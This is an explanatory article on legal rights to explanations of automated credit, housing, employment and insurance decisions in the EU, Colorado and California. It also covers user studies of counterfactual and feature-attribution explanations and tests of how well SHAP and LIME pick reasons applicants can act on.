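Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers a creditor's assessment of a consumer whenever that assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the result. Consumers therefore don't have to establish whether the officer or the software made the decision.

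The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) sets out that this must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. If a creditor used automated processing and rejects the application, it must tell the consumer about these rights, so people should learn of them when they need them.

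Courts have had almost no time to interpret the article, so it is still unclear how much detail the explanation must contain. Górski argues for a broad reading, partly because technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can use. Under this reading, a lender would have to justify its decision in legal terms as well as describe how the model produced it. The text of the article allows this reading but does not clearly require it. A lender might comply by explaining that its model weighed income, savings and length of residence and that the total fell short.

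Another part of Article 18 may do more for borrowers than the right to an explanation. Creditors must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances," and may use only what is necessary and proportionate. They may not use social networks as a source. Lenders limited to financial facts will have fewer proxies to cite and will more often give reasons that affect repayment. But the limit is loose, since the shops where Kevin Johnson used his American Express card could arguably count as information about his expenses.

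### The AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that also covers some decisions outside credit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if the AI did not make the decision alone. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

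Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems used to evaluate creditworthiness, choose and promote workers, admit students, and price life and health insurance. It does not list car or home insurance, or tenant screening by private landlords. A tenant in Europe therefore usually has to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision was solely automated.

Article 86 may add little for credit. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere, so Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive. That seems correct for ordinary consumer loans, but it is less obvious for mortgages, which the directive excludes, or for a loan to a self-employed person's business. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still cover whatever the other laws leave out.

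The start date is also unclear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Article 86 and for most duties concerning high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's draft applied the postponement to Chapter III, which defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation could have started on time, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which takes effect sixteen months later. Applicants may therefore not be able to rely on the right before December 2027.

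### Reasons to contest and reasons to act on

The European texts require information about the logic and effects of automated decisions, the system's role in them and their main elements, but none mentions changes the person could make. This fits their purpose, since in the Dun & Bradstreet case the Court of Justice treated the explanation chiefly as a means of exercising the rights in Article 22, including the right to contest the decision.

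A reason can serve that purpose well and still be useless as advice. Górski gives the example of a borrower who is told that the lender would have approved the application had they been 50 or younger. This describes a change in the data that would have reversed the result, so it resembles the Court's own example. The borrower cannot change their age, but they learn that the model counts it against them, and they can take that to a lawyer or an equality body.

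An explanation can also tell people what to change without helping them contest the decision. "Three thousand euros more in savings would have been enough" gives a borrower a useful target but little to dispute, unless the bank has recorded the savings wrongly. To contest the decision, the borrower might instead need to know that the model gave great weight to their postcode. A lender with room for only one short explanation may have to choose between giving a target and helping the borrower contest the decision, and European law gives it more encouragement to give a target.

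### Colorado: principal reasons beyond credit

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. When the replacement passed, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

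Colorado's trigger is broader than the GDPR's. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. If the outcome is a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms, the organisation has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it.

The official summary of Colorado's act does not mention giving reasons for a decision, but the state's attorney general added that requirement by regulation. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required a specific statement of the principal reasons, in language borrowed from federal credit law. The department revised the draft in October and had adopted rules by early December, so some of the details may have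 changed. The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that several provisions of the October version went beyond the statute. A business could make the same argument against the duty to give reasons.

In the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, and so is "health condition information." Neither phrase includes a direction of change. On this point the draft asked for no more than Regulation B does. Like Regulation B, it also made an organisation name any single fact that led to automatic refusal. It went further in three ways:

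- **Inferences.** If an employer rejects someone because it inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and location, it must disclose the inference and the data behind it.
- **Scores.** A landlord that charges a larger deposit because of a risk score must disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the data used to produce it.
- **Missing information.** If the file was incomplete, the organisation must say what else it would need to make a decision.

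The rule on inferences addresses a weakness of correlational reasons. A job applicant whose notice lists only "geographic location" has to guess why the employer cares where they live. If the notice also explains that the employer took their location as a sign of poverty, the applicant can see how the reason worked and may well want to dispute that inference.

The rule on missing information comes closest to requiring an actionable reason. In the draft's example, an employer drops someone from a pool of job applicants and tells them to supply five years of employment history and all current professional licences. The person then knows what to do, but the employer may ignore the documents unless the person also requests a human review. Even then, the person gets only a decision, which could be another rejection.

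### Colorado's rules for credit, jobs, housing and insurance

For credit refusals, the draft left the stated reasons unchanged. A lender that sends a proper federal notice need not write a separate Colorado statement of reasons, but it must add instructions for finding out about the tool and its data sources, and an explanation of the applicant's rights to correct data and seek human review. Those additions could help someone whose record contains a mistake, but an applicant with a correct record would still be given a reason such as "length of residence."

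Colorado's law matters more for decisions where federal law requires no notice. The draft rules gave the example of a bank that uses a tool to send an overdue card debt to collectors. The bank would have to say that it had inferred the customer's likelihood of repaying from their location, credit score and payment history. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection among financial services.

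The duty to explain a rejection is new for most employers, because federal law generally requires an explanation only when they used a report from a company such as a credit bureau or background checker. In one of the draft's sample notices, a software developer missed a promotion because of her evaluation scores over six years and her score on a technical test. She might retake the test, but the employer doesn't have to tell her whether a better score would be enough. An employer that uses outside reports and sends the federal notice can also rely on that notice if it adds the information Colorado requires.

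The samples for housing are more informative. A tenant learns that the landlord set the deposit at $2,500 because the application "did not provide sufficient rental history." A home buyer refused a grant learns that their income exceeds the programme's limit of $75,000, and can work out by how much. This is possible because the programme applies a fixed cut-off to one fact. A score built from many facts has no fixed cut-off for any one of them, because the income an applicant needs depends on everything else in the file.

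In the insurance sample, a homeowner is told that the insurer rejected their claim because of their previous claims and a prediction of future claims based on where they live. They can't withdraw the earlier claims, and few people would move house to improve the prediction. The explanation might still support a complaint that the insurer rejected a valid claim because of what it expected to happen later.

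People who receive these notices can correct factual errors but not the opinions, predictions or scores that an organisation derives from the facts (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The August draft gave organisations 45 days to complete a review and barred the reviewer from using automated decision tools, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The adopted rules also specify when a company can decline.

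Under the draft, an organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law. This would restore for Colorado much of what the CFPB said in its withdrawn circular on complex models. But enforcement may be light. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a business 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber of Commerce complained that this was too vague for businesses to plan around.

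### California: an explanation on request

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, take effect on the same day. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance. Their trigger is also much narrower, as Zweifel-Keegan describes, because the tool must replace human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many small businesses are exempt because of their size.

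A business must give notice before it uses such a tool. Afterwards, a person can ask what the system is for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business's answer must include the system's parameters. The applicant with 55 points could therefore learn that each year at the address is worth five points, which no US federal rule requires a lender to reveal. They would also need to know the pass mark, but it is unclear whether the lender has to include it when explaining how it used the score.

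Few people refused a loan will be able to test this, because California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial-privacy and credit-reporting laws, and that includes most of a lender's file on an applicant. Although California's rules list lending among the decisions they cover, they will probably matter more to tenants and workers than to loan applicants. Colorado's act covers data sets that the California rules leave out, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

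Unlike Colorado, California requires a business either to let people opt out of the automated decision or to let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. Employers and schools are exempt if they use the tool only to assess how well applicants would perform, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected job applicant may therefore be entitled to an explanation but not to an appeal.

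### Decisions with no duty to explain

The state laws and Article 86 apply only when software plays a part in a decision, whereas US credit law applies either way. Under Colorado's new act, for example, a landlord must explain a rejection if they consulted a score, but not if they acted on a hunch.

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also excluded several uses of software, including advertising, search results, content moderation, fraud prevention and checks for money laundering. It did not cover tools that only organise information for a human reader, without scoring or ranking anyone. The fraud prevention exclusion could matter a good deal to an honest applicant whom a bank's software has wrongly flagged.

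In California, a landlord who uses an automated tool to raise a tenant's deposit may not have to explain the decision, because the state's rules cover the provision or denial of housing and not its price. In Europe, a company refused a loan has no rights under the GDPR, which protects only individuals. The US duty to give reasons also covers companies.

| Law | Trigger | What the person can learn | Must it include a direction of change? | Correcting or contesting |
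|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | Refusal or worse terms, by human or machine | Principal reasons; key factors if the lender used a credit score | No | Dispute errors in a credit file; no right to appeal the refusal |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | No, though the Court of Justice suggested a way to give one | Correct data; human intervention and a right to contest in most cases |
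| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | No | Express a view; request a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | No | None in the article itself |
| Colorado (August 2026 draft) | Adverse outcome that a tool materially influenced | Principal reasons, inferences and scores | No, but any missing information must be identified | Correct facts; human review where commercially reasonable |
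| California | Significant decision without human involvement | On request, the system's logic, its output and how the business used it | No | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

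## Do people take the stated reasons as advice?

When a lender gives "length of residence" as a reason for its decision, applicants who want advice have to infer it, because the lender hasn't told them to stay at their current address. In experiments, many people readily make such inferences, and they often assume that a fact about the model is a fact about the world.

### Advising a friend on his salary

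Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The study included nine features. An advanced degree and the sector Tom worked in could plausibly affect his pay. An office plant and a smart watch seemed irrelevant. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse were more likely to result from a high salary than to produce one. The other two were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips.

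The control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for every feature. According to the plant explanation, the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant.

Everyone then answered three questions about each feature on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they expected employees with this feature to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. The first question is about prediction and the last is about cause. For example, people who live in penthouses tend to earn a lot, but renting a penthouse does not raise a person's salary.

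| Groups compared | Is it a good predictor? | Should Tom act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and control | Different (p = .03) | No significant difference (p = .74) |
| Explanation and control | Different (p = .002) | Higher with explanation (p < .001) |
| Explanation and prediction | No significant difference (p = .36) | Higher with explanation (p < .001) |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups really thought alike.)

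The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend acting on the features, but did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

Unlike a lender, Tom's employer doesn't consult the AI system, so he gains nothing by changing its prediction. A lender does act on its score, so following a counterfactual can help an applicant get a loan even when it has no effect on repayment. The experiment therefore shows that people can be misled about whether a change will improve the actual outcome, but not that loan applicants would be wrong to expect acceptance.

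### A warning about correlation

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment tested a remedy on 271 new participants. It used the same three conditions and questions, but half the people in each condition also read a warning. In the explanation condition, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that the features might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and were reminded of it before answering.

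Among people who didn't get the warning, those shown counterfactuals were again the most willing to recommend action. The warning significantly reduced that willingness (p = .01), to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. But in this experiment, seeing only the prediction also made people more willing to recommend action than the control group, and the warning did not significantly change that. The warning seems to have removed the added effect of the counterfactuals but not the effect of the prediction.

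A lender could add a similar sentence to its notices at almost no cost, but would have to word it carefully. Telling an applicant that "length of residence is only a correlation" might stop them from believing that staying at the same address will make them a better borrower. It might also persuade them that staying won't help them get the loan, which could be false.

Neither experiment shows what people do when they want credit themselves. No lender had refused the participants anything. They recommended changes for Tom, a fictional person, and did not have to make those changes themselves. For some features, they were also told to assume that he had the money and time. Someone who badly needs a loan might try anything the lender mentions, or might be much more sceptical of the stated reason. The participants also read full counterfactual sentences, which are closer to the European Court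 of Justice's example than to the two or three words in a typical US notice.

### Do people discount implausible reasons?

Common sense may protect people from bad advice. In the salary experiments, people gave the office plant low ratings and the degree high ones regardless of what they had read about the AI system. The German consumer who asked what his flat had to do with his finances was plainly unwilling to accept the reason without question.

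But people seem to have discounted the implausible reasons only partly. They thought a plant was unlikely to help Tom, though less unlikely once they had read the counterfactual. Tešić and Hahn found that the counterfactuals clearly affected recommendations about seven features, including the plant (p < .001). They found no significant effect for the other two, the degree and the sector (p = .12), perhaps partly because those ratings were already high and had little room to rise.

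Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in fields that people know less about. Credit scoring is probably one of them.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people object when a decision rests on poor reasoning. In this research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, the researchers showed 8,860 adults five invented credit applications and asked them to accept or challenge each decision. One applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their available credit, but the algorithm rejected them solely because of debt collection accounts. The researchers counted this as an error.

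Of the people who saw only what data the algorithm had available, where the data came from and how the applicant compared with others, 77% challenged the rejection. The share was 71% among those who saw which features the algorithm had used and how much each mattered, and 59% among those who also saw the average for past applicants, the data sources and the exact rule. In another case, where the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000, 51% of those who saw only the description of the data objected, compared with 31% of those who saw the rule.

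Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people given the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it but didn't ask whether it made sense. People who saw more of the algorithm's logic were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although on average they were worse at it. Accepting a reason isn't the same as acting on it, but these results cast doubt on whether applicants will usually recognize a bad one.

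The same experiment is more encouraging about reasons that leave out the direction of change. In the group that saw only the description of the data, 86% worked out without being told that having fewer debt collection accounts would make approval more likely. Omitting the direction probably does little harm for a feature like this, but people would be more likely to guess the wrong direction for the age of a car.

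### Reading a direction into a number

No direct replication of the salary experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) had already argued that readers would mistake such explanations for claims about the world. If an unemployment model assigns someone a high risk partly because they are over 55, a reader may conclude that age itself causes long-term unemployment.

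In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, whose request for a higher card limit had scored 31, and said what he could change to reach 50. All nine could tell from the attributions which features had mattered most and whether each had counted for or against him. But four took the numbers to show whether to raise or lower a feature's value. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them."

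Increasing a feature named in an explanation does not necessarily improve the outcome. A feature can count against someone because it is too high, as debt often is. Even when a higher value would help, it may do so only up to a point. To find out what an increase would do, someone has to run the model again with the higher value.

The participants often stayed mistaken even after seeing other explanations that did contain the answer. Several kept their first reading and either took the new material as confirmation or ignored it when it didn't fit.

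Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, about half of them with feature attributions. The explanation did not answer some of the questions, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation." People who saw only the attributions and a brief description of them got 68% of the answerable questions right. Their overall accuracy of 49% implies that they recognised only about 37% of the unanswerable ones.

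Other participants had first practised with a chatbot. When someone asked for something the attributions couldn't show, one version explained why they couldn't show it. Its users recognised about 50% of the unanswerable questions, by the same calculation. Another version also gave an explanation that did answer the question, and its users recognised about 73%. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test, so people had learned something about the limits of attributions. They seem to have learned it better when they also got the information they wanted, which is a reason for lenders not to rely on a warning alone.

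### Explanations people like and explanations they learn from

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared how well people understand different explanations. Their 127 participants used an imaginary app that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group was told only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases with no explanations or feedback.

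Across both stages, the counterfactual group judged 64% of cases correctly, the causal group 61% and the control group 59%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Half the drivers were over the limit and half under, so guessing would have produced about 50%, and none of the groups had learned the system very well.

Opinions of the explanations differed more. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted them more. Causal explanations scored slightly below a bare statement of the result, but the difference was not significant. A US notice resembles the causal explanations because it names a feature but usually gives no alternative value.

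Warren and colleagues also found that practice helped people with features that take one of two values, such as a full or empty stomach, but not with numerical ones such as weight. That is discouraging for credit, where many features are amounts or lengths of time. The study is less informative about reasons that are only correlated with the outcome, because drinking does raise blood alcohol and participants were right to treat it as a cause.

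Even a counterfactual explanation, which gives a value that would have changed the decision, leaves people to work out how to reach that value. A directive explanation also names an action. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) wrote three explanations for each of fifteen lending decisions. The first was a counterfactual, such as the income the customer needed. The second added a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt, and the third a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. In 810 rankings, 54 people put the specific action first about half the time, the general action 26% of the time and the counterfactual 24%.

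However, these participants were playing the loan officer, so they chose what they would tell a customer rather than what they would want to hear. Their preferences also varied with the scenario and how feasible the action seemed. Telling a customer to sell their car may be helpful or insulting, depending on how the customer gets to work. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the rankings can't show whether a real customer who followed one would get the loan.

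Later work suggests similar limits. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises earlier user studies and reports that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than feature importance, but that one that doesn't fit their needs may be worse. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared causal and counterfactual explanations of automated devices in homes and offices. In scenarios where the user could change nothing relevant, the two kinds differed only in wording.

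### What consumers do with credit information

Surveys suggest that notices don't explain much. In a survey of 200 lenders by the credit scoring company VantageScore, more than three-quarters worried that consumers didn't understand the disclosures, and only 10% thought their customers understood the reason codes well (CNNMoney, 2014). These are lenders' opinions, and the survey didn't test their customers. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports that nearly two-thirds of 2,199 cardholders surveyed in 2025 said they had little or no understanding of how issuers decide on requests for a higher limit, though some of them may never have received a notice.

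*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports the best field evidence on behaviour, from a randomised trial of more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender. All of them could see their FICO score and two reasons for it on the lender's website. About 90% also got quarterly emails saying that the score was available, which raised the share who looked at it in the first year by about eight percentage points.

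After a year, 17.5% of the control group had a recent payment at least 30 days late. The emails reduced this by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average score by 0.7 points. These changes are small, but most people who got the emails never looked at their score. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, the people who looked because of the emails became 9 percentage points less likely to have a late payment, and their scores rose by about 8 points. The effect on late payments had faded by the end of the second year, but the gain in scores largely lasted.

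The reasons on the page may not have contributed much. About 30% of borrowers saw reasons that did not directly suggest an action, such as how long their accounts had been open. The emails significantly reduced late payments among these borrowers too. Homonoff and colleagues could not separate the effect of the score from that of the reasons, because everyone who opened the page saw both.

A follow-up survey offers a clue about what helped. Over 90% of the control group already answered correctly on all but one of the questions about which behaviours are good for credit, and the emails didn't improve on that. They did make people less likely to overestimate their own scores. These borrowers apparently knew that they should pay on time, but some didn't know how badly they were doing. (Only 3,511 people answered the survey, and they had better scores than the rest.)

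Learning where they stood is close to what the senators wanted for applicants in 1976. But a late payment is unusually easy to interpret, because paying on time is a good way to raise a score and is also what the lender cares about. The trial gives little evidence about what people would do with a reason such as "length of residence."

Credit information doesn't always help. *Nudging Credit Scores in the Field* reports on an experiment in Boston in 2013 and 2014. Some low- and moderate-income taxpayers who had signed up for credit advice received monthly texts with their financial goal, their score range and reminders to pay bills. People with middling scores paid more reliably, but their scores didn't rise. People who started with high scores ended up with lower ones because more of their debts went to collection. Perhaps the texts reassured them too much.

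### After a refusal

No known study has measured what refused applicants do after reading a notice. Sallie Mae's customers already had loans, their average age was 25, and no lender had just turned them down when they looked at their scores. Nobody seems to know how many refused applicants read the reasons, how many change something because of them, or whether those who do are more likely to get credit or repay it.

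Lenders could find out some of this fairly easily, since they write the notices and can see who applies again. When a lender rejects applicants because of how long they have lived at their address, it could randomly word the reason as "length of residence" or "too short a period of residence," then compare how many in each group reapply, how many it accepts and how many of those repay.

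## Can feature-importance scores find reasons a person can act on?

Before a lender can write a reason for refusing a loan, it has to choose which features to name. With a points system, it can do this by simple arithmetic. Lenders that use machine learning often rely on feature attribution and name the features that contributed most to the refusal. Both methods identify what counted against the applicant, but in tests on lending data, they often picked features that the applicant could not use to get the loan.

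### Comparing an applicant with the average

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B approves two methods for choosing the principal reasons for a decision. Both select the features on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

The applicant with 55 points has an income of $40,000, one year at their current address and $5,000 in savings. Suppose the averages for all applicants are $45,000, six years and $10,000, while the averages for those who barely pass are $42,000, three years and $6,500.

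| | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average just above the pass mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 42 | 2 |
| Years at address | 5 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Savings | 10 | 20 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 95 | 40 | 70 | 15 |

Both methods rank length of residence first, though it is the one feature the applicant can't speed up. Either another $7,500 in savings or three more years at the address would get the loan, and saving the money might be quicker. The methods rank savings second because they measure how much the applicant differs from other people, and the applicant differs less on savings. They don't account for the time or effort a change would take.

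The gaps are also a poor guide to how much the applicant has to change. If the applicant stayed long enough to match the three years of those who just pass, the score would be 65, and the lender would refuse again. Matching the average applicant's six years would raise the score to 80, 10 points more than necessary.

The main reason identified for a credit decision can depend on which applicants the person is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their revolving credit. Against a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the delinquency explained most of the difference in scores. Against passing applicants whose payment histories were more like the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use explained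 the most. The applicant's record and the model were the same both times. The difference matters to the applicant, who can reduce credit use by paying down a card but can only wait for a delinquency to age.

The two methods in the commentary date from 1982, and the CFPB's now-archived blog post *Innovation spotlight* acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to AI models. A points system assigns points to each feature separately. In a more complex model, one feature's effect can depend on the others, so the lender needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the features.

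### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. To apply it to a credit score, the lender starts with a baseline record, such as that of the average applicant, and switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values. It notes how much the score changes when it switches each feature, then averages these changes over every possible order of switching. For feature *k*, the result is:

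φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

K is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *k*. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which the lender switches exactly the features in S before *k*.

Three features can be switched in six orders. Under the simple scoring rule, switching from six years at the address to one takes off 25 points in every order, because the points for residence don't depend on income or savings, so the average is −25. Likewise, the average is −5 for income and −10 for savings. The three averages add up to −40, the difference between the applicant's 55 points and the average score of 95.

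These are the gaps used in the first method in the commentary. SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, usually compares a person with a whole group rather than with one baseline record. This makes no difference for a score that just adds up points, as long as SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the applicant's other features. On a traditional scorecard, SHAP with all applicants as the baseline therefore gives the same reasons as the 1982 method, and the same applicant who acts on them will again have to wait three years.

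Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, adapted the idea to refusals. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare the refused applicant with a single reference applicant whom the model would approve. They leave the choice of reference open. They report that a common practice is to set every feature near its best value, but a lender could also use medians, or the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant.

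LIME, the other well-known attribution method, makes many small changes to the applicant's record, runs each altered record through the model and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the attributions. The simple scoring rule is already linear, so LIME would return roughly the rule's own weights of 1 point per $1,000 of income, 5 per year at the address and 2 per $1,000 of savings. Length of residence would therefore rank first for every applicant, including someone who has lived in the same house for forty years. The order also depends on the units. If the lender counted residence in months, the weight on residence would fall to about 0.4 and savings would rank first, so the lender would have to put the features on a common scale before ranking them.

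Nair and colleagues think LIME is unsuitable for explaining a refusal when the applicant is far from the approval threshold, because a formula that fits the model near the applicant may not fit it near the threshold.

### Changing an input and changing the world

Attribution methods work by changing the numbers that go into a model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes these inputs from the real characteristics they describe. The inputs cause the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the applicant's life. For example, a lender can change an applicant's years at their address from one to four and see the score rise from 55 to 70. The applicant hasn't actually lived there any longer, so the test doesn't show what else would have happened to them in those three years, or whether they would have become more likely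 to repay.

The distinction matters because one version of SHAP has a misleading name. Whenever SHAP leaves a feature out, it has to fill the space with something:

- **Conditional SHAP** uses values from people who resemble the applicant on the features already included.
- **Interventional SHAP** uses values from everyone in the comparison group, whether they resemble the applicant or not.

The second version does involve an intervention, but only on the model's inputs, whereas the housing scheme in the earlier example kept real people at their addresses.

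Janzing and colleagues describe an example in which the two versions give different scores. A model outputs the value of one yes-or-no feature and ignores a second feature that always has the same value as the first. Half the people have a 1 on both features and half have a 0 on both, so the average output is ½. For a person with a 1, the output is ½ above average, and SHAP divides that difference between the features. Interventional SHAP assigns all of it to the feature that the model uses. Conditional SHAP assigns ¼ to each, because the ignored feature perfectly predicts the other one.

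Suppose a lender's model counted only late payments, and everyone with a late payment also drove an old car. Conditional SHAP would attribute half of a refusal to the car. Replacing the car would not change the score, and a lender that named it in an adverse action notice would break the rule against giving reasons that the system did not score. Janzing and colleagues' preference for interventional SHAP therefore seems right for these notices.

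*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that that version mixes values from different people, so it can test the model on records unlike any in the data, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The conditional version avoids this but requires a separate model of how the features are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley attributions at least state which kind they computed. Causal variants, such as the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), use knowledge of how features affect one another.

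### How often the named features would help

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and colleagues (2024) tested whether applicants could act on the features that SHAP and LIME select. They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on three public lending datasets. For each person a model refused, they listed up to four features with the highest attributions, following CFPB guidance on how many reasons to give.

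They then checked every feature to see whether it was responsive, meaning that the person could get approved by changing that feature alone. They were generous about what people could do, and ruled out only changes that were plainly impossible, such as becoming younger. The results for logistic regression were:

| Share of refused applicants | FICO home-equity data | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
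|---|---|---|---|
| Could pass by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Could pass only by changing several | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could not pass at all | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP list had no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME list had no responsive feature | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

The 77.3% figure for FICO's data makes SHAP look worse than it is. For 59% of the people refused, changing a single feature would not have been enough, so any list would have failed this test. Changing two of the listed features together might have helped some of them. Among the 41% who had a responsive feature, SHAP listed at least one for a little over half, and LIME did for about 18%.

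In the German dataset, nearly three-quarters of the people refused could have passed by changing one feature, but SHAP did not pick a responsive feature for any of them. People could change only 9 of the dataset's 36 features.

An obvious fix is to remove the features people can't change before choosing the top four. When Cheon and colleagues did this for SHAP, the share of lists with no responsive features fell from 100% to 65.1% on the German data, but only from 77.3% to 70.3% on the FICO data. People could change many of the remaining features, but doing so would not change the decision.

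People who could not pass at all had what Cheon and colleagues call a fixed prediction. Their invented example is a model that considers only whether someone is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. In the data, most younger people with that much in savings repaid, while most people in every other group did not. The most accurate model therefore approves only younger people with that much in savings, so it refuses a 65-year-old no matter how much they save.

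On FICO's data, the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions was 22.2% under logistic regression, 31.3% under random forests and 53.1% under XGBoost. SHAP still produced a list of features for each of these applicants. One list included the share of available revolving credit in use, which most readers would take to mean that paying down their cards would help.

### The applicant who had to earn less

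Someone who sees only the name of a responsive feature may still change it in the wrong direction. In a further test, Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the Give Me Some Credit data, with amounts such as income kept as exact figures. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of the people refused. About a fifth of those people could have got the loan by changing their income, but some would have had to reduce it. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved through a change in income only if it fell by at least 581.

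Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have got them approved, but cutting it to 55% would not. Below about 50%, they would have been approved again. Someone who paid off as much as they could might have landed between the two approved ranges and still been rejected.

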